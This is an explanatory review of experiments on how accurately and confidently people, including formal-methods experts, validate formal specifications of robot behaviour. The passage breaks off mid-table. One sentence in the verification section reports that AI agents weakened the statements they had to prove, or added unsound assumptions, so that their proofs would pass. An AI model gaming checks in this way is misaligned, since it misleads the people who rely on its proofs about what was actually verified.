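# Does expertise in formal methods make people better calibrated when they validate AI behavior?

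## What it means to validate a formal specification and to be well calibrated

Formal methods use mathematical logic to describe and check systems. An engineer writes a formal specification, a logical statement of which behaviors a system may produce, and then tries to prove that the system never does anything else. The seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert C compiler both have proofs of this kind.

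Robotics researchers have also proposed having people read specifications. A robot's learned control policy is often a neural network, and nobody can predict what the robot will do by looking at the network's numbers. A formal specification is a formula with an exact meaning that a reader can put into English. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) describes a common assumption in the field that people can therefore read a robot's specification and judge whether the robot will behave as they want. Experts in formal methods are the obvious candidates to do this. Whether they do it better than other people is a separate question from whether their confidence indicates when they are right.

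### Verification and validation

Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls the exercise that won him over to formal methods as a student. He described a communication protocol in a modelling language and wrote the property he wanted in temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. He then gave both to SPIN, a model checker, which searches through the states a system can reach. SPIN found a run of the protocol that violated the property. Either the protocol or the property had a bug, but SPIN could not determine which.

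Other tools require more work from the user. With a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, the user has to write out the whole argument, and the software checks every step. A program verifier such as Dafny requires less work than a proof assistant because the programmer adds conditions to the code and an automatic solver tries to prove them.

All of this is verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that what the specification allows is what people want. NASA gives its engineers a question for each: "Was the end product realized right?" for verification, and "Was the right end product realized?" for validation. Hurley and colleagues take the distinction from an IEEE software standard, which ties validation to intended use and users' needs. They admit that some fields define the two terms differently or doubt that they are distinct.

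Verification used to take a great deal of work. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proofs run to about 165,000 lines. Language models have reduced that work, a change Donaldson dates to the best models of late 2025. He points out that nobody has to trust the proofs such a model writes, since the checker rejects wrong ones. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) specifies that the proofs rule out crashes at 239 entry points, under stated assumptions about how the code runs and limits on its inputs.

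A proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, however, and Donaldson thinks careful review of specifications matters more now that AI writes the proofs. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) makes the same point about theorems. The checker verifies only the formal statement, which may mistranslate the one the mathematician had in mind. Automation may introduce more of these errors. In the case studies of *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), AI agents tended to weaken what they had to prove, or to add unsound assumptions, when doing so let the proof pass. The paper proposes that a human expert own and audit the specification.

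Sometimes a machine can do part of the validation too. In 2026, Anthropic also published a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days and the Lean proof checker had verified. A separate program then compared the theorem it proved with the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and confirmed that they matched. This worked because people had already written the intended statement in Lean, whereas a company with a new delivery robot has no such reference for what it wants.

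Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that only the user can settle whether a specification is right. For example, a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. Experts can miss gaps too. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers labelled as "strong" a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and ruled out repeats, but an empty result always meets both requirements, even when the lists share elements.

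### A robot that meets its specification and loses

Temporal logic builds its statements from a few operators, and two of them are enough here. As Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gloss them, G(x) means that x always holds and F(x) means that x holds at least once. The letters stand for "globally" and "finally", though "always" and "eventually" are easier to remember. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the subject of their work, events simply follow one another in steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and measured quantities:

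- G[a,b](x) means that x holds at every moment from a to b.
- F[a,b](x) means that x holds at some moment from a to b.

Here x can be a comparison, such as "the nearest opponent is more than one space away".

Hurley and colleagues built a small grid game to find out how well people read such formulas. A robot wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one space of an opponent. The opponents stand still. Suppose that the robot follows this specification, where ∧ means "and":

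F[0,30](robot at goal) ∧ G[0,20](every opponent more than one space away)

In English: reach the goal by step 30, and stay clear of opponents until step 20.

For example, the robot could start at the west end of a row, with the goal 24 squares to the east and one opponent just north of the 22nd square. The robot moves one square per step and heads straight for the goal. At step 20 it is still two columns short of the opponent, so it has fully met the second requirement. At step 22 it is right beside the opponent and loses. The route still satisfies the whole specification, because it also meets the first requirement by reaching the goal at step 24.

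Many other routes win. The robot can drop one row south, travel east and come back up, which takes 26 steps and never brings it closer than two spaces. A detour of two rows takes 28 steps and one of three rows takes 30. The specification allows all of these, but it is still invalid. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), which reports an earlier experiment with a similar game, defines a specification as valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins. Changing the 20 to 30 would repair this one. So would moving the opponent 40 squares away from the start, because the robot could not get near it in time. Validity therefore depends on the setting as well as the formula.

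A trace is one particular run of a system, recorded as a sequence of states. Checking a trace and validating a specification are different questions, and they are easy to confuse because the same formula appears in both:

- Checking a trace: does this plan satisfy the specification?
- Validating: does every plan that satisfies the specification do what people want?

The straight route passes the first check, so the specification fails the second. The route is a counterexample, a behavior that the specification allows but people do not want. One counterexample is enough to prove a specification invalid, but three winning plans, or even three thousand, do not prove it valid. With five options at each step (four directions, or waiting), there are 5³⁰ sequences of 30 moves, about 9 × 10²⁰. Many of these break the specification or run off the grid, but far too many remain to check by hand. A careful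 reader looks for where the formula leaves a plan free, here in the ten steps after step 20, and works out the worst thing the plan could do there.

If no plan can satisfy a specification, it is trivially true that every satisfying plan wins. But a robot with no permitted plan is useless, and Siu and colleagues count such specifications as invalid.

Judgments can be scored in this artificial game because its designers defined winning exactly, so each judgment has a right answer. Hurley and colleagues use the winning rule as a stand-in for wishes that are much harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists." When nobody has the right answers written down, a reviewer can still be right or wrong, but nobody can score the reviewer's judgments until something fails.

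### Accuracy, and the lean towards approval

Accuracy is the share of a reviewer's judgments that are right. It is the first thing to measure, but it reflects both the reviewer's ability to tell good specifications from bad ones and their general tendency to approve specifications.

Suppose a lenient reviewer and a strict one each judge 100 valid and 100 invalid specifications. The lenient reviewer approves 90 valid specifications and 60 invalid ones. The strict reviewer approves 40 valid specifications and 10 invalid ones. Each is right 130 times out of 200, an accuracy of 65%, but the lenient reviewer approves six times as many invalid specifications.

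Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgments of this kind, gives each component its own number. Let H be the share of valid specifications that a reviewer approves and F the share of invalid ones (this F has nothing to do with the temporal operator). The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then:

- ability to tell valid from invalid: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
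- lean: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where a negative value is a lean towards approval

Both reviewers have a d′ of about 1.03, so they distinguish valid from invalid specifications equally well. They differ only in how much doubt they need before rejecting one, which gives the lenient reviewer a c of about −0.77 and the strict reviewer a c of about +0.77. Siu and colleagues call the tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is "affirmation bias".

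Accuracy also depends on how many of the specifications are valid. If 90% are valid, the lenient reviewer's accuracy rises to 85% and the strict reviewer's falls to 45%, even though neither reviews any differently. Someone who approves everything would get 90%. High accuracy in a workplace where most specifications are valid is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can do the main job of catching invalid ones.

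### Confidence

Suppose that reviewers also state, with each judgment, the probability that they are right. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the reviewers are right. A perfectly calibrated reviewer is right on 80% of the judgments to which they assign a probability of 0.8. Calibration cannot be measured from a single judgment, and small samples give imprecise estimates. For someone who is right 60% of the time, accuracy measured over ten judgments has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

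Overconfidence is the amount by which a person's average confidence exceeds their share of correct answers. It is a coarse measure of calibration because being too confident on some questions can cancel out being too doubtful on others.

Resolution is how much a person's confidence differs between right and wrong answers. A reviewer who is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. The reviewer's confidence accurately reflects the overall error rate but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

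The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines these in one figure. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of accuracy. Squaring the error rewards honesty. If the true chance of being right is p and a reviewer states c, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest when c equals p. Overstating or understating the chance of being right therefore worsens the score on average.

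Here are two invented reviewers with 100 judgments each.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 60 |
| Confidence when right | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Average confidence | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Overconfidence | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Resolution | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.3025 |

For A, the 50 right answers each contribute (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the 50 wrong ones each contribute 0.5² = 0.25, which averages 0.205. For B, the 60 right answers each contribute 0.0225 and the 40 wrong ones each contribute 0.7225, which averages 0.3025. B is more accurate than A but, measured by overconfidence, much worse calibrated. If B had answered "0.5" to everything, its average would have been 0.25, which is better than 0.3025.

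The strict, level-by-level version of calibration gives a different verdict. Every judgment that A marked 0.6 was right and every judgment that A marked 0.5 was wrong, so A's stated numbers miss by 0.4 at one level and by 0.5 at the other. B has a single level and misses by 0.25. On this measure A is the worse calibrated, and A's better Brier score has to come from somewhere else. An exact identity shows where. Write a for overall accuracy. Then the Brier score equals:

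(average squared miss at each confidence level) + a(1 − a) − (spread of hit rates across the levels)

The hit rate is the share of right answers at a given confidence level, and the spread is its average squared distance from a. For A the sum is 0.205 + 0.25 − 0.25, and for B it is 0.0625 + 0.24 − 0. A's whole advantage comes from the last term, because A's confidence, though cautious, separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. B could remove the first term by saying 0.6 throughout. That would lower B's score to 0.24, which is still worse than A's 0.205, and it wouldn't help anyone find B's mistakes.

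Real reviewers do not sort their answers as cleanly as A does, but the example shows that the choice of reviewer depends on what the manager receives. If the manager receives only a yes or a no, B is the better choice because B is right more often. If the manager also receives the reviewer's confidence, A is far more useful, because a manager who knows A's record can send every 0.5 back for a second look. B's 0.85 looks more reassuring, but B gives it to every answer, including the 40 mistakes, so it doesn't help the manager find them.

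### What a five-point scale can measure

Most of these quantities require confidence to be stated as a probability, but experiments on formal specifications have often used less precise ratings. Siu and colleagues asked for a rating on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". These ratings don't correspond to specific hit rates. Suppose a reviewer ticks the fourth point on every question and is right 70% of the time. The reviewer is perfectly calibrated if the fourth point means "about 70% sure", but overconfident by 20 percentage points if it means 90%. The form does not record which meaning the reviewer intended, so a researcher who converts the five points into 0.2, 0.4 and so on is inventing the probabilities.

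Resolution is easier to measure than calibration on a five-point confidence scale. Whatever the fourth point means to a given person, it means more confidence than the third, so we can ask whether that person's ratings are higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Comparing average ratings also assumes that the five points are evenly spaced, but this is a milder assumption than measuring calibration requires. Hurley and colleagues set out to test what they call calibration, but one of their tests compares confidence ratings on correct and incorrect answers, which is a test of resolution by the definitions above.

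Comparisons of confidence ratings between groups are less reliable. If experts rate themselves higher than novices do, they may be more confident, or they may use the words differently. Ratings can be evidence of overconfidence only when confidence far exceeds accuracy. A person who ticks "very confident" on nearly every question and gets more than half of them wrong is overconfident on any ordinary reading of the words.

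## Experiments that compared people with and without formal-methods training

Only two published experiments appear to have given formal specifications to people with and without formal-methods training, scored their verdicts and asked how confident they were. Both came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, one by Siu and colleagues in 2023 and the other by Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, in 2024. Only 20 of the 117 participants across the two studies counted as familiar with formal methods, which limits what anyone can conclude about experts.

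### A claim that nobody had tested

Siu and colleagues first searched a large database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, but none used that research in its method. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

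That audit was small, a single search of one database, but a much larger one from the same laboratory had a similar result. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128 of them (0.7%) had tested their explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because the team opened only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts used terms such as "user experiment" and so missed any that ran a test without saying so there. They calculate that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%.

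The claim of interpretability has persisted since the audits. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) introduces temporal logics as "a compact and interpretable language", although it adds that writing them is error-prone, particularly for non-experts.

### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues recruited members of the public through an MIT volunteer pool and found experts by emailing formal-methods research groups other than their own. Sixty-two adults finished the experiment.

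The game was capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding red opponents, who never moved. Participants learned the rules and the notation, worked through practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case paired a starting map with a specification, and there were three possible answers:

- valid
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy the specification
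- invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on the five-point scale. They earned $5 for finishing and 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the top scores, which gave them some incentive to answer correctly.

Each participant saw the specifications in one of three formats: the raw formula, the same formula in English words with each condition on its own line, or a decision tree. The specifications were 17 to 49 symbols long. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

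On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than the 33% expected from picking among the three answers at random, but slightly worse than the 50% expected from always answering "valid", since half of the 60 specifications were valid.

The format made no significant difference to participants' scores, although they said afterwards that they preferred the English text. The English version contained no logical symbols, so it should have helped if strange notation had been the main difficulty. The hard part was more likely working out everything that a plan could do while still obeying the rules, which is equally hard in English.

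### The lean towards "valid"

Accuracy depended heavily on whether the specification was valid. Siu and colleagues compared each person's counts of right and wrong answers and expressed the difference as Cohen's d, which divides it by a standard deviation. By a common convention, 0.8 is a large effect, though Lakens (2013) warns in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that such benchmarks are arbitrary. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones on valid specifications (d = 0.82), but wrong answers outnumbered right ones on specifications that allowed a loss (d = −1.12).

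This pattern, called affirmation bias, is a safety problem because the cases people missed were the ones in which the robot could lose. Siu's team suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. People who do this will correctly accept every valid specification, but they will also accept nearly every dangerous one. The team also found signs of a similar bias when they reanalyzed Greenman and colleagues' data on linear temporal logic.

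The published effect size of −1.12 probably overstates how often people approved a dangerous specification, because it also counts a harmless mistake. People who rejected the specification because they thought no plan could satisfy it scored zero, just like people who approved it, even though rejecting it would have kept the robot off the field.

The researchers found no significant difference in how often participants familiar and unfamiliar with formal methods chose each of the three answers. The difference closest to significance was for "no plan can satisfy it", at p = 0.025, but the researchers had set a threshold of 0.017 to allow for three comparisons. With so few experts, the test could easily have missed a real difference. It also did not account for whether answers were right, so an expert who approved the right half of the specifications would look the same as one who approved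 the wrong half.

### Familiarity and accuracy

Participants rated their own familiarity with formal methods on a five-point scale. The researchers later lowered some ratings because a few participants' written explanations showed they had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic.

People with higher ratings tended to score higher. The rank correlation was ρ = 0.279, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. If there were no relation, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.019). The relation is weak, however, and familiarity accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in people's ranks (0.279² ≈ 0.08). The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 62 participants, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.49.

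Siu and colleagues also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the chance of a right answer. Familiarity was a significant predictor (p < 0.001), as were education and the validity of the specification. That p-value is much lower than the correlation's 0.019, but it may overstate the evidence because the 62 people gave 1,860 answers, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The paper mentions no adjustment for this. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn that researchers who count observations instead of people will find significance too easily. The correlation is the safer figure because it counts each person once.

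On accuracy, then, the 2023 experiment favors the experts by a small margin. Their confidence is another matter.

### Familiarity and confidence

Siu and colleagues divided the participants into 49 people with a familiarity rating below 4 and 13 with a rating of 4 or 5. They then calculated each person's average confidence on right answers and on wrong answers.

The 49 people who were less familiar with formal methods were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (p = 0.002, d = 0.123). The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were highly confident throughout, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

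MIT News reported that experts did slightly better than novices and were far more confident. If familiarity with formal methods raises accuracy a little and confidence a lot, overconfidence grows with it. The paper plots both groups' confidence but reports no test of whether the levels differ, and such ratings are hard to compare between groups. Still, the familiar group was highly confident on a test where the average score was 45% and its own advantage was slight. That gap between confidence and accuracy is wide enough to count as overconfidence.

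The second result, about right and wrong answers, became a stronger claim as researchers restated it. In their results, Siu's team wrote that the data were "consistent with" equal confidence in both cases. In their discussion, they wrote without that caution that the familiar group was highly confident whether or not its answers were correct, unlike the unfamiliar group. A year later, Hurley and colleagues cited the finding as showing that expertise "decouples accuracy from confidence". The experiment was too small to establish that claim, which would matter greatly for expert sign-off because it would mean that an expert's confidence has no resolution.

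### How likely 13 experts were to show an effect

A non-significant result is informative only if the test had a good chance of finding the effect. That chance, called the power of the test, can be worked out here from the published figures:

1. In a paired comparison of 49 people, p = 0.002 corresponds to a t of about 3.3, where t is the average difference divided by its standard error.
2. Lakens gives the formula for turning this into an effect size for paired data: d_z = t/√n. Here that is 3.3/7, or about 0.47. The average person's gap between confidence when right and confidence when wrong was therefore 0.47 times the standard deviation of those gaps.
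3. Suppose that the experts had exactly the same effect. Thirteen of them would produce a t of around 0.47 × √13, or 1.7. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a group of 13 needs a t of at least 2.18.
4. Chance would sometimes push the result over that line. Allowing for this, the test would come out significant about 34% of the time.

So even if the experts' confidence tracked their accuracy as well as everyone else's did, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the relationship two times out of three. Detecting it 80% of the time, a common minimum, would require about 38 experts. This calculation is probably optimistic, because it assumes the 0.47 is accurate, and effects that reach significance in modest samples tend to be overestimates.

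The 0.47 is on a different scale from the d of 0.123 that Siu and colleagues reported for the same 49 people. The 0.47 compares the average gap with how much the gap varies from person to person, which determines whether a test will detect it. The 0.123 appears to compare the gap with how much people's confidence varies in general, which is more useful for judging whether the gap matters. If so, both figures can be right, but by Lakens's formulas the correlation between people's confidence on their right answers and their confidence on their wrong ones would have to be about 0.97.

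Each participant had a habitual level of confidence and hardly moved from it. If those levels had a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, average confidence in right and wrong answers would differ by about an eighth of a point. The novices' confidence was detectably related to their accuracy, but it was almost useless to a manager trying to find their mistakes.

### Whether the two groups differed

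Showing that expertise separates confidence from accuracy requires a test of whether the experts' gap was smaller than the novices' gap, and Siu and colleagues report no such test. They tested each group separately and contrasted a significant result in one with a nonsignificant result in the other. Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, describes this as a common error in applied research, because one result can be significant and another not without any significant difference between them. Makin and Orban de Xivry give an example with two groups of 20 in which nearly identical relationships fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

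The published numbers are enough for a rough version of the missing test. The case most favorable to the claim is that the 13 experts showed no gap at all. If their individual gaps varied as much as the novices' did, the difference between the groups would be 0.47 with a standard error of √(1/49 + 1/13), or 0.31. That difference is not significant (t = 1.5, p ≈ 0.14). The result could change if the experts' gaps varied much less, as they might if most experts were near the top of the scale, but checking this would require the individual data.

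Crowding at the top of the scale can also hide an expert's resolution. An expert who feels 90% sure of one answer and 99% sure of another may tick "very confident" for both, so the form records no difference between them. Asking for probabilities could have captured it.

None of this shows that experts' confidence tracks their accuracy. The data are consistent with a small positive relation, no relation, or perhaps a slightly negative one. Researchers would need more than 70 people in each group to distinguish an expert gap of zero from a gap like the novices' with 80% power.

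### Making people show their work

Hurley and colleagues then asked whether people would judge specifications better if they had to produce examples. The idea came from active learning, in which students use the material as well as reading it. They used the grid game from the earlier example.

The 55 participants came from the same volunteer pool, with a few more recruited by email for their expertise in formal methods. Each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid and rated their confidence. They worked under one of three conditions:

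- The control group simply gave an answer.
- A second group had to draw routes first. To answer "valid" they needed three routes that satisfied the specification and won, and to answer "invalid" they needed one that satisfied it and lost.
- A third group did the same with software that rejected any route that broke the specification.

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew routes without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%. All three groups scored significantly above the 50% expected from guessing but did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

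Again, the lack of a significant benefit does not show that there was no benefit. The researchers left out four people who had thought aloud as they worked and eight who had given up, so each condition had about 15 people or fewer. The feedback group had a five-point advantage over the control group, but the published spreads imply a 95% interval from about −6 to +16 points, so feedback could still have produced a useful improvement.

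Among people who drew routes without feedback, 34% of the routes did not satisfy the specification they were meant to illustrate. Some missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored whole parts of the formula. Right answers tended to come with routes that satisfied the specification when it was valid, but wrong answers did when it was invalid.

This can happen when a person does everything asked, drawing three legitimate winning routes and answering "valid", but misses the route that loses. Another person might draw a losing route that the specification forbids, answer "invalid", and be right by accident. Some of the 65% must be verdicts of this second kind, where the reviewer would give a false reason if asked to explain the rejection.

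One participant took a better approach and started from the worst plan that the rules allowed. This person first imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, ruled that out, and then asked whether it could reach the goal in time.

The affirmation bias did not clearly reappear in this experiment, where the validity of a specification had no significant effect on whether people judged it correctly. The drawing task may have worked against the bias, since people had to draw three routes to answer "valid" and only one to answer "invalid", but the researchers did not test this explanation. The bias was large in 2023, and the 2024 result suggests that it depends on how the task is set up.

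### Experience in science and engineering

In a 2024 experiment, familiarity with formal methods did not predict accuracy. This is weak evidence about experts, because hardly any took part. Participants rated their familiarity at 2.00 out of 5 on average, and only seven rated themselves above 3.

Hurley and colleagues' participants varied more in their experience with science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Those with more STEM experience were more confident, both when they were right (r = 0.320) and when they were wrong (r = 0.530). The researchers write that this confidence "is substantiated by better performance".

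The paper's own analysis does not support that claim. Across all participants, STEM background had no significant relation to accuracy. The strongest evidence comes from the control group, where the correlation between STEM experience and score was 0.599. That is high, but it missed the paper's threshold for significance (p = 0.030 against 0.016). It also appears to be based on only 13 people, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.86.

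Better performance would in any case justify only part of the pattern. People who are right more often should be more confident on average, but that doesn't mean their extra confidence should be greatest on the answers they get wrong. If confidence does rise faster with experience on wrong answers than on right ones, then experienced people's confidence is a poorer guide to their mistakes. The 2023 result seemed to show this for experts in formal methods.

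The resemblance is suggestive, but the 2024 paper reports no test of the difference between 0.530 and 0.320. Outsiders can't run one either, because both figures come from the same people and the test requires the correlation between their two confidence averages. Experience in chemistry or mechanical engineering is also a poor proxy for training in temporal logic. Finally, participants had little resolution to lose, since their confidence was not significantly higher on right answers than on wrong ones in any of the three conditions.

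### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

The average rose from 45% to 65% between experiments, but too much else changed to conclude that people had improved.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Rated 4 or 5 for familiarity | 13 | 7 |
| Judgments per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from guessing | 33% | 50% |
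| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

The number of possible answers matters most. A person who recognized that a specification was invalid could still score zero with the three options in 2023, by choosing the wrong reason, but would get full marks with the two options in 2024. A crude correction is to calculate how far participants got from the score expected by guessing to a perfect score. In 2023 they covered (45 − 33)/(100 − 33), or 18%, of that distance, and in 2024 they covered (65 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 30%. This narrows the difference from 20 points to 12. But the correction assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options, and the 2023 participants plainly favored "valid".

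The remaining differences would have affected scores in opposite directions. The 2024 specifications were longer, which should have made them harder, but the 2024 analysis excluded people who gave up, which probably raised the average. The control group scored 62% without any special help, so most of the apparent improvement did not come from drawing routes.

### What "familiar" measures

Both studies identify experts by asking people how familiar they are with formal methods, which is a weak measure of skill. A researcher who proves theorems about temporal logic and a programmer who once took a course might both rate themselves 4, and neither rating shows whether the person can read a formula correctly. Lowering the ratings of people who had misunderstood the question removed some non-experts from the expert group, but the ratings still could not be used to rank the actual experts by skill.

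Self-rating is a particular problem when the outcome is confidence, because some people use the upper end of any scale. They will rate both their familiarity and their confidence high, so the two will be correlated even if training has no effect on confidence. Accuracy does not have this problem, because the researchers scored it against the rules of the game. The finding that familiar people are more confident is therefore more open to doubt than the finding that they are slightly more accurate. A short test of temporal logic at the start would have sorted people better. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman and colleagues deliberately asked the researchers they surveyed about prior exposure instead of having them rate their own expertise.

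Neither experiment can show what training does, because participants were not randomly assigned to receive it. People who go into formal methods probably already enjoyed logic, had studied more mathematics, and were perhaps more confident. The 2023 regression controlled for age and level of education, but it counted a doctorate in history and a doctorate in computer science as the same level. To find out whether training improves accuracy or inflates confidence, someone would have to teach formal methods to a random half of a group and test everyone afterwards.

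Whether training itself makes people better at checking specifications matters a great deal to a company that plans to send its existing staff on a course. It matters less to a company hiring a reviewer, which only needs to know whether the available experts are good at the job.

### Whether experts should have to do this by eye

People who work in formal methods can reasonably object that both experiments asked experts to validate specifications by eye, which they seldom do in practice. Engineers normally give a specification to a model checker, according to MIT News.

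Siu and colleagues accept much of this. They note that experts tend to use specifications for other purposes and may never have practiced checking them by hand. They suggest that experience in breaking rules could be more useful than experience in writing them, and recommend looking at how auditors and quality-assurance staff are trained. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers and forensic accountants too. Siu's team also decline to apply their figures to real robots, because their participants did not know how often specifications in this game were valid, as an experienced operator might, and a wrong answer cost them 67 cents, whereas an operator's mistake could cause an accident or lead to the loss of a job.

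The complaint explains the experts' low accuracy better than it explains their confidence. Someone who knows that a task is unfamiliar and that colleagues use software for it has good reason to be unsure, but the experts were highly confident even after practice questions with feedback.

Model checking also works best when the goal can be stated exactly. In capture the flag, the researchers could write down exactly what counts as winning, so a machine could have compared every permitted plan with that definition without needing a human verdict. Help is needed more in the proposals that rely on expert readers, which concern robots whose users cannot fully write down what they want. A model checker can still find runs for a person to look at, but the person has to decide whether each run is acceptable and whether the search has covered what matters.

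The researchers were testing the field's own claim that specifications are interpretable. In the 25 papers they audited, that claim was not limited to experts with a model checker.

### Experiments since 2024

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between people with and without formal-methods training, though a few are similar in other ways.

The most encouraging study is *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), in which participants with no training in logic used an interface to ask questions about an AI agent's behavior in a version of linear temporal logic. The paper reports that they could express behaviors as queries and understand the results. This does not contradict the two validation experiments, because the tasks are so different. Participants asked to see particular runs, such as one where the agent changes lanes, whereas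 validation is about every run that the rules permit. Some participants also had trouble with constraints on what happened between the start and the end of a run, and most often ignored them. Overlooking a constraint is a much more serious error when approving a specification than when picking out a video clip. The study had no trained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have done better.

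The closest thing to a replication is a study of ordinary programming, though it did not compare people by their training in formal methods. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found that 86 programmers correctly judged 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. This is the same lean towards approval, in a different notation and a larger sample. More experienced programmers were not detectably more accurate.

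*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned, more direct test of reading, in which software engineers and language models will answer comprehension questions about formal specifications. To catch readers who answer from memory, one question in each set will have no answer in the specification, and one specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause. The engineers will all be new to both notations being tested, so the results can show which notation is easier to read but not whether training helps.

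## Experiments on how trained people read logic and formal notation

The two Lincoln Laboratory experiments included only 20 people who were familiar with formal methods. Other researchers have tested far more trained people, but on smaller tasks: drawing a single conclusion from a specification, translating a formula into English, or deciding whether a proof is valid. The first two are steps in validating a specification. Judging proofs is probably the closest thing to validation that a whole profession does routinely.

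### Drawing conclusions from Z

Z is a notation for specifying software, based on logic and set theory. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, describes four experiments with 120 people who knew some Z and had training in logical deduction. Most were university staff, and the rest were 26 students and 22 professionals from software companies. On average, participants had used Z for 4.6 years. They worked unsupervised and without time pressure.

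One of the experiments was about "if … then" rules. A typical problem concerns a program that monitors a nuclear reactor, and its rule, in slightly simplified notation, is:

coolertemp > Maxtemp ⇒ ¬(status = Ok)

In English, this means that if the cooler is above its maximum temperature, the program does not report "Ok". Suppose the program has just run and did not report "Ok". What can you say about the cooler's temperature?

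It is tempting to answer that the cooler was too hot, but the right answer is "nothing". The rule restricts the program only when the cooler is too hot. When the cooler is at a safe temperature, the program may report anything, so a report other than "Ok" is possible in either case. People can try to draw four conclusions from a rule like this, and only two of them are valid:

- The cooler is too hot, so the report is not "Ok". (valid)
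- The report is "Ok", so the cooler is not too hot. (valid)
- The cooler is not too hot, so the report is "Ok". (a fallacy called denying the antecedent)
- The report is not "Ok", so the cooler is too hot. (a fallacy called affirming the consequent)

The rule in this specification does not prevent false alarms, because a program that never reports "Ok" satisfies it. Someone validating the specification could easily make the last mistake and conclude otherwise.

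Participants drew the simplest conclusion, the first on the list, correctly 98% of the time. Depending on the version of the problem, up to 30% of them denied the antecedent and up to 45% affirmed the consequent. The paper describes affirming the consequent as the hardest case, but reports average accuracy of 85% for it and 73% for denying the antecedent. The paper probably swapped the labels on these two averages, because affirming the consequent is also the hardest case in its statistical model, and the model's coefficients closely fit the averages once the labels are switched.

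Realistic content seemed to help in one of the four experiments, where people who read about reactors and libraries got 90% right and those who read about colors and shapes got 79%. In the other three, the group given abstract content did better on many of the tasks.

### How much experience helps

In the experiment on "if … then" rules, people who rated their own expertise in Z more highly tended to give more correct answers (R = 0.45), as did people who had used Z for longer (R = 0.41). Only about 40 of the 120 people took part in this experiment, so the 95% interval for the first correlation is wide, roughly 0.16 to 0.67. These results are still clearer evidence that expertise improves accuracy than those of the capture-the-flag experiment.

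Most of the improvement came early, however. Vinter and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the chance of a right answer from the type of problem and the person's level of expertise. For problems about colors and shapes that invite people to affirm the consequent, their formula gives these chances:

| Self-rated expertise | Predicted chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
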